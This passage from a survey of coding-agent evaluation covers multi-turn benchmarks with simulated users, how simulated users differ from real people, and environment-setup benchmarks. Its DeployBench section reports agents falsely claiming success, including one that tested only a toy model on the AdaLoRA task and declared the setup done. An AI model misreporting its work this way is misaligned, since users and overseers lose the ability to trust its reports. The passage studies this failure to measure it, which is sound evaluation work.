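In SWE-Interact and the JetBrains experiment, the full specification came from an existing benchmark. For *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had language models create 30 longer tasks, each with about 20 subtasks and a reference solution of 768 changed lines. Four simulated users with different levels of knowledge worked through every task with 13 models. The final column gives the share of tests for the requested functions that passed at the end, averaged over the models. This measure gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the resolve rates in SWE-Interact.

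| Simulated user | Goal | Checks on the agent's work | User turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | changes midway | none | 13.6 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | stable | none | 7.8 | 30.5% |
| New developer | changes midway | single checks | 25.8 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | becomes more detailed | systematic | 25.9 | 78.5% |

The new developer and the architect sent almost the same number of messages, but the architect's sessions passed more than twice as many tests, so the number of messages can't explain the difference. Claude Opus 5 passed only 28.4% of the tests with the non-coder, but it was capable of passing most of them, since it passed 93.6% with the architect.

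Eleven of the models also attempted each task from one long message containing all the requirements. They passed 60.3% of the tests this way, compared with 75.9% with the architect and 21.8% with the non-coder. All eleven did better with the architect than with the single message, and worse with each of the other three users. So models can score higher when the work is spread over about 26 turns.

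Agents working with the architect had advantages beyond clear instructions. The simulator can run the hidden tests, and when it plays the architect, it systematically checks the agent's work and reports concrete evidence. An agent given a single message got no such feedback and was limited to 2,000 steps in total, while an agent in conversation had up to 250 for each user turn. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repaired far more failures when they knew which tests had failed, so some of the 15.6-point gain over the single message probably comes from the architect's checks.

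The simulator playing the non-coder has instructions to start with a confidently wrong idea and correct itself later. In one session it complained that the date labels in Matplotlib, a plotting library, looked squashed, and asked for larger text. Claude Opus 5 found that the spaces between the words had disappeared and explained that larger text would be just as cramped. The simulated user agreed and dropped the idea.

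The agents passed only 30.5% of the tests with the product manager, whose goal was stable, so wrong directions alone can't explain the low scores. Product managers and non-coders also accept work without checking it, and neither can describe the code that the tests call. Deng and colleagues caution that their four users differ in several ways at once, so the results don't show how much each difference matters. A test of expertise alone would have to keep the goal, the checks and the stopping rule the same for every user.

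### Weighing the explanations

What the agents were told probably explains more of the disagreement than the number of messages does. The JetBrains splitter copied technical details exactly, while SWE-Interact's simulator rephrased the requirements and sometimes left one out. SWE-Interact passes a solution only if the whole task is correct, so even rare omissions can cause many failures. If a simulator includes each of 15 necessary details 98% of the time, the agent receives all 15 in only 74% of sessions. In SWE-Journey, too, scores were lowest with the users who could say the least about the code.

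Vague openings seem to be less of a problem, at least for strong models. Raghavendra and colleagues turned each SWE-Interact task into a list of goals and used a model to check how many the agent's first plan covered. The best agents' plans covered over 80% of the goals, before the user had revealed most of the details. On a task about matching authors in a library catalogue, GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average, yet most of their attempts failed the tests. Their work usually matched what the user wanted in broad terms but got a detail wrong.

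Forgetting is a more plausible explanation, since it accounts for about a third of the failure labels. Forgetting may depend on how much work the agent does between messages. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that work by showing agents the entire conversation history before they wrote any code. Each of its five coding tasks had several histories that led to the same final requirements. One stated the requirements all at once, while the other four either split them up or began with a rule that the user later replaced or withdrew. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time when the requirements were stated at once and 78.7% on average with the other four histories.

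Wu and colleagues still see a problem, because in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the others. Chance could produce a similar number, since an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten, whatever the history, will fail at least one of four further attempts 34% of the time. SpecPath therefore provides little evidence that reading requirements spread over several messages is hard on average, but its five tasks are too few to rule out trouble with particular kinds of revision.

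If agents don't struggle to read the messages, they may struggle because of their own earlier work. GPT-4o's poor recovery after a full recap also suggests this. The JetBrains agents also built on their own early code without clearly doing worse, but nothing they were told later was meant to overturn it. In SWE-Interact, the agent has to guess exact names and structures, build on those guesses and then rework the code one correction at a time. With each correction, it may break something or miss another place that needs the same change.

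Early stopping explains some of the results for weaker models. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, so it never received many of the requirements. It had about three exchanges per session, compared with around seven for most other agents. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 kept going, so early stopping doesn't explain their losses. Scripted experiments can't detect early stopping because they send the next message whether or not the agent would have stopped.

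A user who reacts to the agent's work can raise or lower its score. In SWE-Journey, the architect and the non-coder both react, with opposite results. Scores can also differ widely when the turns are scripted. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, and most scored 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds than on whole sequences. However, the agents started each single round from a correct reference solution, while in the sequences they used their own code and had to stop after a failed round. Accumulated mistakes could produce that gap even if every request were clear.

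The choice of tasks may also matter. SWE-Interact chose its 75 tasks for their layered requirements, whereas the JetBrains set contains nearly every public task in SWE-bench Pro, including many with little to reveal gradually. The two experiments had no models in common. An easy first check would be to compare results on SWE-Interact's 25 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with results on the same tasks in the JetBrains data, although 25 tasks could reveal only a very large difference.

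### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing studies each contain part of the right design. A better experiment would use the same tasks, models, harness and step limits throughout, and give every agent six versions of each task:

1. the original description in one message;
2. a complete rewrite in the user's style, also in one message;
3. the rewritten text in several fixed messages, with no coding until the last;
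4. the same fixed messages, with coding after each one;
5. a simulator that holds the same information and reacts to the agent's work;
6. everything the simulator said in version 5, joined into one message for a fresh agent.

The difference between versions 1 and 2 measures the effect of rewording, which SWE-Interact can't separate from the other effects. Versions 2 and 3 differ only in whether the agent has to collect the requirements from several messages, and versions 3 and 4 differ only in whether the agent starts work before it has them all. Any further change in version 5 would come from the user's reactions, including anything the simulator leaves out.

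Version 6 helps to separate the user's mistakes from the agent's. If a fresh agent fails when given everything the simulator said, the simulator may have left something out. Comparing the result with version 2 would show whether the task is too hard. If the fresh agent succeeds where the first one failed, the information was sufficient and the first agent handled the conversation badly. The joined message would have to mark which corrections came later, and remarks about the first agent's code would need rewording to make sense on their own.

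The experiment would need more tasks than SWE-Interact has. Suppose one task in five changes from success to failure, or the reverse, between two versions. With 75 tasks and one attempt at each, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points. That is enough to detect Opus 4.8's drop from the one-message version to the neutral simulator, but not the seven-point difference between the neutral and demanding simulators. With 300 tasks, they could detect a difference of about seven points. At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues paid for Opus 4.8, running all six versions on 300 tasks would cost about $15,000, plus the cost of the simulator.

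## Simulating the user and counting corrections

A benchmark that includes user reports of broken features needs someone to play the user and notice what is broken. Most multi-turn benchmarks use a simulated user, because hiring developers for every run is expensive and two developers may react differently to the same code. Replaying a recorded developer's messages word for word doesn't work either, because a new agent will make different mistakes. SWE-Interact took the simulated user's goals from existing benchmark tasks, while SWE-Together, which Wu and colleagues published in June 2026, took them from recorded sessions with real developers.

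### Turning a recorded session into a task

Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections, about half of them from SWE-chat. A script kept sessions that had several genuine user messages, code edits by the agent and an identifiable public repository, and dropped those in which the user had written most of the final change. A language model then rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment, a live service or private login details. For each remaining session, an agent tried to restore the project to its original state and write tests and instructions for the simulated user. This produced 109 tasks, or 0.97% of the original sessions.

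The instructions list what the original user wanted and the conditions under which that user stepped in. The agent being tested starts with the user's real first message. Each time it finishes a turn, the simulator gets a summary of what the agent did, wrote and changed, along with a record of the simulator's own earlier decisions. The simulator stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at outside material. For example, if the original user complained that a new setting had no effect, but the setting works in the new agent's version, the simulator should leave that complaint out.

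### Grading against a fixed rubric

Tests written for one solution can reject another valid one, so Wu and colleagues use them only as evidence. Before any agent attempts a task, a model writes a rubric, a list of goals with weights that add up to 1. A judge model inspects each agent's final code, runs checks and decides which goals the code meets. The score is the total weight of those goals, and 0.85 or more counts as a pass. An agent that meets every goal except one with a weight of 0.2 scores 0.80 and fails.

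Seven models attempted each task twice in the same harness. The last column of the table gives the average User Correction, which measures how much the simulator had to correct the agent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^2 | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
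| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

With 109 tasks, the margin of error on a single run is about nine percentage points, so the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance.

The reference solutions, which are the code changes from the original sessions, pass only 78% of the time. About 35% of the goals they miss are about process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining the change to the user, and no patch can meet those. In other cases, the extracted patch left out work that was spread over several commits, or the original session never fixed the main bug. Agents also lose points on process goals, so their pass rates probably understate how often their code worked. The 78% is not exactly comparable to the agents' pass rates, because it covers only the 93 tasks with a usable reference patch.

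### Counting corrections

User Correction is meant to separate agents that reach the same result with different amounts of help. A model labels every message from the simulator. A correction states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge only raises a doubt or hints at a problem. The measure for one attempt is

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 · nudges

The simulator might send three messages: "The export still drops the header row", "Are you sure this handles empty files?" and "Now add a quiet mode". The first is a correction, the second is a nudge, and the third is a new request, which doesn't count, so User Correction is 1.2. The measure doesn't account for effort, so a one-word objection weighs as much as a correction that took an hour of testing to write.

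Across the seven models, User Correction and pass@1 have a correlation of −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that stronger agents need less intervention. The correlation does show that User Correction reflects the quality of an agent's work, at least when the models differ a lot.

With only seven models, though, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.54 to −0.99. Much of the correlation comes from the weakest model, MiniMax-2.7, and without it the correlation is −0.81. Among the four models with pass rates between 52% and 58%, the correlation is positive, because the two GLM models passed slightly fewer tasks than the other two and also needed slightly fewer corrections.

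A strong correlation would be unsurprising, because faulty work both draws corrections and lowers the final score. It doesn't show that User Correction measures anything the pass rate doesn't. The only two models with the same pass rate, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also have the same User Correction. A better test would compare attempts at the same task that ended with the same score, and check whether some agents consistently needed more corrections.

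The count also depends on which problems the simulator detects. If it accepts broken work, User Correction falls, even though a real developer would have had more to correct.

### How the builders checked the simulator

Intent Coverage measures whether the simulator kept to what the original user wanted. A model splits the recorded session into separate requests and matches the simulator's messages against them. Recall is the weighted share of the original requests that the simulator conveyed, and precision measures how far its messages stayed within the original scope. Then

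Intent Coverage = 0.7 · recall + 0.3 · precision

If the simulator conveys four of five equally important requests and half of its messages stay in scope, the result is 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.71. Recall has the larger weight because leaving out a request can change the task.

Six of the seven models had an Intent Coverage between 0.70 and 0.72, and GPT-5.5 had 0.68. The simulator therefore seems to have behaved similarly with each agent, which makes their scores comparable. But it may not have been faithful to the original users, since recall was between 0.71 and 0.74, meaning that it left out about a quarter of their requests on average. Some of those omissions were probably right because the agent had already done the work, but others may have made an agent fail on a requirement it never received, as sometimes happened in SWE-Interact.

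Wu and colleagues also showed four annotators 156 pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and asked them to pick the real user. They picked the simulator in 46% of 312 judgements (confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so the annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. This is good evidence that the simulator writes like a developer, but little evidence that it objects to the right things, because a natural-sounding message can still approve code that doesn't work.

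### What keeping one session in a hundred does

The sessions that SWE-Together filtered out are not a random sample. The filters remove deployment work, pull request handling, private code, sessions that only explore or discuss code, and all single-message sessions, which make up half of the JetBrains sample. The remaining sessions are multi-turn work on public projects that ended in a code change someone could reconstruct and check.

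The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. Requiring a concrete outcome probably favours sessions that went well, which would make the tasks easier than typical work. Requiring several user messages removes requests that the agent handled without a follow-up, which would make the tasks harder. The 109 tasks still allow a fair comparison between agents, but the 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 does not estimate how often it would satisfy a developer in an ordinary session. The builders could get some idea of the bias by comparing the kept and rejected sessions on features that every recording has, such as length, types of request and how often the user objected.

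A benchmark can keep far more conversations if it doesn't replay them. In *Conv-to-Bench*, dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026) merged all of a user's messages into one complete instruction and a checklist for grading the answer. They kept 387 of 545 programming conversations. The conversations came from chat logs, so there was no repository to restore. Merging the messages turns a multi-turn conversation into a single-turn task, and only 256 of the 2,851 checklist items came from users' comments on the assistant's answers.

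### Knowing when to ask

An agent can avoid some corrections by asking a question before it builds the wrong thing. The agents in the SWE-chat sessions rarely did so. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on 300 tasks, half from SWE-bench Pro and half about writing database queries. In each task, human annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts, such as the value a parser should return when it fails. The agent can notice many of these problems only after it starts work. It can question a simulated person, who gives the missing fact if asked about it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

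The benchmark's measure, Ask-F1, penalises both asking too little and asking too much. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of missing facts the agent obtains, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that obtains four of five facts by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

In the main results table, four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the programming tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts. When they had to ask for the missing ones, they solved 1% to 9%. This drop exaggerates how poorly the models gathered facts, because missing a single fact is enough to fail a task. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, whereas in ordinary work a sensible guess is often right. Recall, the share of missing facts the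 models obtained, is more informative here, but it was also low, at 24% to 36% in the programming tasks.

### Users who change the code

The simulated user in HiL-Bench can only send messages. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is also true of SWE-Interact, SWE-Together and *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which tests code repair from underspecified requests. Real developers also edit files themselves. In the SWE-chat data, *SWE-Touch* found code changes attributed to the user in 59% of sessions.

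Their benchmark adds such edits to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A separate agent writes each edit, a small, plausible change that conflicts with the task and averages seven lines. The builders check that the reference solution passes the tests without the edit and fails with it. Up to three times, when the agent being tested reaches the affected code, an edit appears in the file with a message from the user.

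Resolve rates fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points over nine models. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth, so an agent's rank when working alone was a poor guide to how well it handled conflicting edits. Small edits that didn't conflict with the task changed the average by only 0.1 points across the seven models that received them, which rules out the interruption itself as the cause. Tan and colleagues found that the user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of the runs in which an agent failed a task it had solved without the edits.

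Keeping that code is not clearly a mistake. The grading is based on the assumption that the original issue still holds and the user's edit is wrong. But a developer who changes the code during a task may have changed their mind, and one who restores the same change after the agent removes it probably wants it kept. The agent should then point out the conflict and ask, but the tests give no credit for doing so. SWE-Touch is better evidence of whether agents notice and check outside changes than of whether they cooperate well.

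### Users who look at the result

SWE-Together's simulator works only with text, so it can't detect that a button is missing from a page. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 50 website projects. The coding agent gets a vague request, such as one for a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts. A second agent opens the finished site in a browser and works through an average of 16 test cases. A language model turns the failures into written feedback, and the coding agent tries again, for up to three rounds.

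GPT-5.4 did best, completing 52% of the projects. It passed 90% of the test cases, weighted by difficulty, but a project counts as complete only if every case passes. Kimi-K2.6 rose from 44% of the weighted cases in the first round to 87% in the third. In the same harness, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-Plus started at about 40% but reached only 75% and 73%. A single round would not have shown how much more Kimi-K2.6 gains from feedback than the other two. When Wang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue for eight rounds, it completed all 50 projects, so the tasks are possible.

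In one comparison, all six models scored 9 to 27 points higher with the vague request and three rounds than with a full specification and one round. Part of that advantage comes from the extra attempts, and part from unusually good feedback. The feedback comes from the same test cases that determine the score, and few real users would check 16 features after every revision. The grading seems sound, since the browser agent agreed with human experts on 93% of 3,576 checks.

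### Simulated users compared with real people

The clearest comparisons come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests such as changing a flight. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start, complained less and were more polite. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for the people.

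More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Prompting one simulator to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like them overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to coding, where the user may have to judge software as well as state a request.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator can change a score. The same agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Part of the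 rise from zero would appear even in new simulated runs, because an agent tends to do better when it repeats tasks that were selected because it failed them every time. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain that way.

The simulated results were also closer to those from speakers of Standard American English than to those from speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

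A simulator that makes agents fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants scored lower when models trained on real users' messages played the user, and attributes the lower scores to weaknesses that cooperative simulators fail to expose. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and agents did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the instructions for their role.

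Simulators may rank agents correctly even when the success rates they produce are wrong. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which rankings from simulated users correlated strongly with those from humans, although only for mathematics tutoring and writing documents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to coding. It replayed 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps, games and automated workflows. It ranked nine agents by how satisfied each of six simulators seemed, and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions.

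The simulator whose ranking of the nine agents came closest to the real one had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with it, which means that about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the right order and six were reversed. The simulator that scored best overall got about ten pairs wrong. The real reactions came from other sessions, so different tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a simulator with this record can separate strong agents from weak ones but can't tell which of two similar agents is better.

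The transcripts show how simulated users go wrong. A real user building a game overlay had complained that it was "just like not updating". The simulated user in the replay made the agent's job easier by naming the faulty line of code and explaining how to fix it. In another session, the user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and another delivered only text prompts for generating them, but the simulated user called both results perfect, which hid the difference between the agents.

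Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator to test existing quality checks. The checks from SWE-Together caught six. User Correction was very good at exposing a simulator that stayed dissatisfied however well the agent did. But the checks missed simulators that favoured one agent or changed goals, and they did no better than chance at recognising one that approved broken work. In one replay, the simulated user switched the video channel to a different subject and still got full marks on the recall part of Intent Coverage.

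Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed alternative checks that caught all ten faults, but they also chose the faults. The checks work much better on large groups of conversations than on single ones. With a threshold that let through only 5% of the faulty conversations, the best check kept just 10% of the normal simulated ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Repeating every task with people would defeat the purpose of a simulator. For a coding benchmark, the people should be developers who know the project well enough to notice when the agent's work is wrong.

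## Testing whether agents can set up the environment

Nearly all the benchmarks described so far place the agent in a project that already runs. A developer who has just downloaded the same project must first install the right version of the programming language, the packages the code imports, and the system libraries those packages depend on. Often the developer must also install a compiler or a database, or set configuration values. Machine-learning projects may also need a graphics driver that matches the installed packages.

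Few projects list all their setup requirements in one place. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvAgent* that the requirements are scattered across documentation, package lists, build scripts and the code itself, and that these sources can be incomplete or contradict each other.

Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a while. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to set up DataHub, a project with Java, Python and web components. The agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The web interface did not fail until seven commands later, so undoing the last command would not have helped. Its build tool needed an old hashing function that Node 17 no longer allows.

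### Why benchmarks supply the environment

A ready-made environment keeps the tests identical for every agent and saves time, because reinstalling a large project for every attempt is slow. Benchmark builders need a working environment for grading anyway, so letting the agent use it takes little extra work. Some builders now prepare the environment automatically. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes a system that builds a project and works out the commands for rebuilding it after an edit and reading its test results.

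However, a benchmark that supplies environments can include only projects its builders managed to install, and those may be a minority. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), an automatic tool found working environments for only 20–30% of repositories when it wasn't given the commands. If projects that are hard to install are also harder to change, for instance because they mix several languages, leaving them out will make the benchmark's coding scores too high.

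### Five definitions of success for one project

Measuring setup requires a definition of a working environment. The Python project rq shows how much depends on the choice. It runs jobs in the background and keeps the list of waiting jobs in Redis, a separate database program. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use it as an example in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*. Suppose an agent installs rq and the packages it lists, but neither the extra packages that the tests use nor Redis itself. Five common criteria would judge the result as follows:

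1. **Installation exits without error.** The environment passes, because the package installer doesn't look for a database or for packages that only the tests need.
2. **Imports resolve.** A program reads the code and looks for an installed package to match each import statement. The missing test packages now cause a failure. Once the agent adds them, the environment passes, still without Redis, because this check doesn't run any code.
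3. **Tests can be collected.** The testing tool pytest loads every test file and lists the tests without running them. This catches packages that are present but fail to load. It usually works without a database, unless a test file opens a connection as it loads. In the run that Pan and colleagues show, the agent started Redis, and pytest then found 690 tests.
4. **Tests pass.** Redis now has to be running, at the address the tests expect.
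5. **A designated program runs.** For rq, a check might start a worker, give it a job and look for the result. This is closest to what a user wants, but somebody has to choose the program for every project.

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results of such criteria can differ. An earlier setup tool prepared 100 Python projects. By the import check, 90% were ready, but only 38% passed when an agent tried the imports inside the container. The 38% also seems to be the tool's overall pass rate under a stricter procedure, in which one model looks for faults, including tests and documented commands that fail, and another confirms or dismisses them. Failed imports may therefore explain only part of the drop. For three setup tools, success rates based on the tools' own signals were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than under the stricter procedure.

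### The first setup benchmarks

Installamatic, from 2024, has an agent try to install 40 Python projects and counts a project as a success if at least one of its tests passes. Its agent succeeded on 21, though Li and colleagues note that this result allows ten attempts per project. ExecutionAgent, published around the same time, uses 50 projects and requires the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests to match known results. Its agent succeeded on 33.

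Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) at JetBrains wanted *EnvBench* to include a larger set of projects, so they chose checks that don't run any tests. A Python project passes if every import resolves, and a Java or Kotlin project passes if it compiles. The best method, an agent using GPT-4o, set up 6.69% of the 329 Python projects and 29.47% of the 665 Java and Kotlin projects.

Those figures are low partly because of how Eliseeva and colleagues chose the projects. They ran a fixed installation script on each candidate and removed the ones it could set up, 62 in Python and 309 in Java or Kotlin. If the agent could also have set up all of these, its success rates on the unfiltered sets would have been about 21% for Python and 52% for Java or Kotlin. The Python check is also strict because a single unresolved import anywhere in the code counts as failure.

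SetupBench, which Arora, Jang and Moghaddam published in July 2025, has 93 tasks, including starting databases and background services, each with its own command for checking the result. On the 54 tasks that involve setting up a whole repository, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 57.4% of the time. Repo2Run, also from 2025, requires an agent to produce a recipe for a container image in which pytest can run or collect the tests. Its agent, using GPT-4o, succeeded on 86.0% of 420 Python projects.

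*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) covers 334 issues from 40 projects in nine programming languages. The agent receives a project, a description of a bug and the correct fix. It has to build the environment and write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded 37.7% of the time.

That percentage understates how often the models could set up a project, because they also had to write a good test. On average, 36% of attempts failed because the container image would not build, and another 3% because the image lacked something the test needed. A further 31% failed because the test script was missing, did not run, or passed on the unfixed code. Environment problems caused only a little over half of the failures.

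All these benchmarks score the final result. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) introduces EnConda-Bench, which also scores the steps. The benchmark plants realistic errors in a project's installation instructions and grades how well the agent plans, diagnoses the errors and repairs them.

### Running published research code on a bare machine

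*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) uses the strictest of the five criteria, which is that a designated program must run. Each of its 51 tasks gives the agent a research paper, the code published with it, and a new virtual machine with little more than the Linux operating system. The papers date from 2008 to 2025 and cover AI, computer systems and scientific computing. Twenty-two tasks need a graphics processor, whose driver the agent must install, and five require building a custom Linux kernel. The agent may not use ready-made containers.

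Wang and colleagues first got every project working themselves and wrote a reference script to repeat each setup. They chose one experiment from each paper and cut it down to a short run that still uses the main parts of the code. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, a hidden checker runs this experiment on the agent's machine. It first searches the log for general faults such as crashes and missing packages, then checks for the output the experiment should produce. The reference scripts pass on all 51 tasks, so every task is possible.

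Five models attempted each task once, in the same harness.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures | Failures where the agent chose to stop | Of these, reported as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 37 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 45 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 47 | 42 | 17 |

With 51 tasks the margin of error is about 13 points, so the order of the top two models could be chance.

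The success rate here also depends on the criterion. Of the 181 failures, 99 passed the check for general faults and failed only the check specific to the experiment. Without that second check, the five models' combined success rate would have been 68% instead of 29%.

Wang and colleagues think the main problem is deciding when the work is complete, because the agent chose to stop in 102 of the 181 failures. But in 32 of those cases it accurately reported only partial success. In another 60 it reported success, and these are silent misses. All the partial reports came from the two weakest models. When the three strongest models stopped by themselves and failed, they always reported success. But 57 of their 89 failures ended at the time or step limit, so the limits ended more of their failed attempts than misjudgement did.

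Users need to know how far to trust an agent's report of success. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 26 tasks and wrongly reported success on 12 others. If it also reported success on all 26 it solved, about a third of its success reports were false.

One of the 12 concerned AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training only a small number of parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's own package, tried it on a toy model and reported success without testing the paper's experiment. The hidden check tried to train the model from the paper for three steps on 64 examples, but it stopped at once because a package needed for that experiment was missing.

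The instructions may have encouraged this. They told the agent to set up the project and run "a simple test", and the agent could not see which experiment the checker would run. A user who named the experiment would probably see fewer such failures. DeployBench is still a fair test of whether an agent can work out for itself what a research project is supposed to do.

Some tasks require programming as well as installation. SILT, a data storage system from 2011, no longer compiles because a library it uses has since removed some functions. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simpler errors and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement for the missing functions, changed eight other files and passed. A benchmark of only well-maintained projects would not test this kind of repair.

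### Newer models and fixed test counts

Counting passing tests has a weakness that Pan and colleagues set out to fix in September 2026. If a missing package stops a test file from loading, its tests may drop out of the total. An agent could then appear to pass every test in a project while a large part of the test suite never loaded. Pan and colleagues therefore determined the number of tests for each project beforehand. If a project has D tests, its score is

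min(tests passed, D) / D

An environment in which 345 of rq's 690 tests pass would score 0.5, however many tests loaded.

To find D for each of 200 Python projects, Pan and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 try three times to set up an environment in which pytest could collect the project's tests. They favoured projects that an agent could not set up in ten steps. They accepted a test count only if two collections gave the same list of tests and the project's files were unchanged, and they kept the largest accepted count. The accepted run cost a median of $1.05 per project.

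They then compared several setup tools, all running the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their own tool, Graph2Env, keeps a graph of what the project needs and what it already has. It got pytest to collect the tests in 81.0% of projects, and on average 59.3% of a project's tests passed. Claude Code reached 71.5% and 50.3%. In the environments Graph2Env set up, over half of the failing tests failed with an error that usually means a service such as a database wasn't running, the same fault as in the rq example.

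Even a perfect environment might not score 100%, because D includes tests that would fail in any environment. The results also provide little information about the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 had already collected the tests in the projects it certified, using more attempts and a tool for checking its work.

Pan and colleagues also rebuilt each environment from the recipe the agent had written. Claude Code failed 57 times, and in 22 of those cases its recipe did not build. Claude Code stops when the tests load in the container it has been changing, and its recipe may leave out one of those changes. The omission matters to a team that has to recreate the environment, though not to someone who only needs the project to run on one machine. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in November. When they stopped their tool, HerAgent, from saving its repairs in the installation script, its success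 rate on SetupBench fell from 90.7% to 25.9%.

Li and colleagues ran HerAgent on four of the older benchmarks, giving it three attempts at each project. In their headline results for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, a project counts as a success if any of the three attempts succeeded. The table also shows the average success rate for a single attempt and the share of projects on which all three succeeded, both calculated from their data. The older models are GPT-4o-mini for the first two benchmarks, GPT-4.1 for SetupBench and GPT-4o for Repo2Run.

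| Benchmark | Older model, one attempt | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, any of three | GPT-5.4, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 60.7% | 67.3% | 80.0% | 46.0% |
| Installamatic | 69.2% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 55.0% |
| SetupBench | 58.6% | 72.8% | 90.7% | 46.3% |
| Repo2Run | 70.6% | 82.3% | 94.0% | 61.2% |

A developer who asks once should expect the single-attempt success rate, which is 12 to 18 percentage points below the headline figure. Missing or conflicting packages caused 63% of the 904 failed attempts across all the models.

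Cheng and colleagues published another benchmark called EnvBench in November, unrelated to the one from JetBrains. It uses 2,108 handwritten checks across 54 projects to test, for example, whether a program has the right version or a build command works. They deliberately used older models, so the results don't show what current agents can do, but they do show that an environment can build successfully and still miss many requirements. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4 produced a container that built and started for 25 of the 54 projects. Its overall score implies that those 25 met only about 65% of the requirements, weighted by importance.

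None of these papers tests the newest models on a setup benchmark. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which provides a ready-made environment. There is no comparable published figure for how often the model can get those projects running from a bare machine.

### Why the percentages do not form a trend

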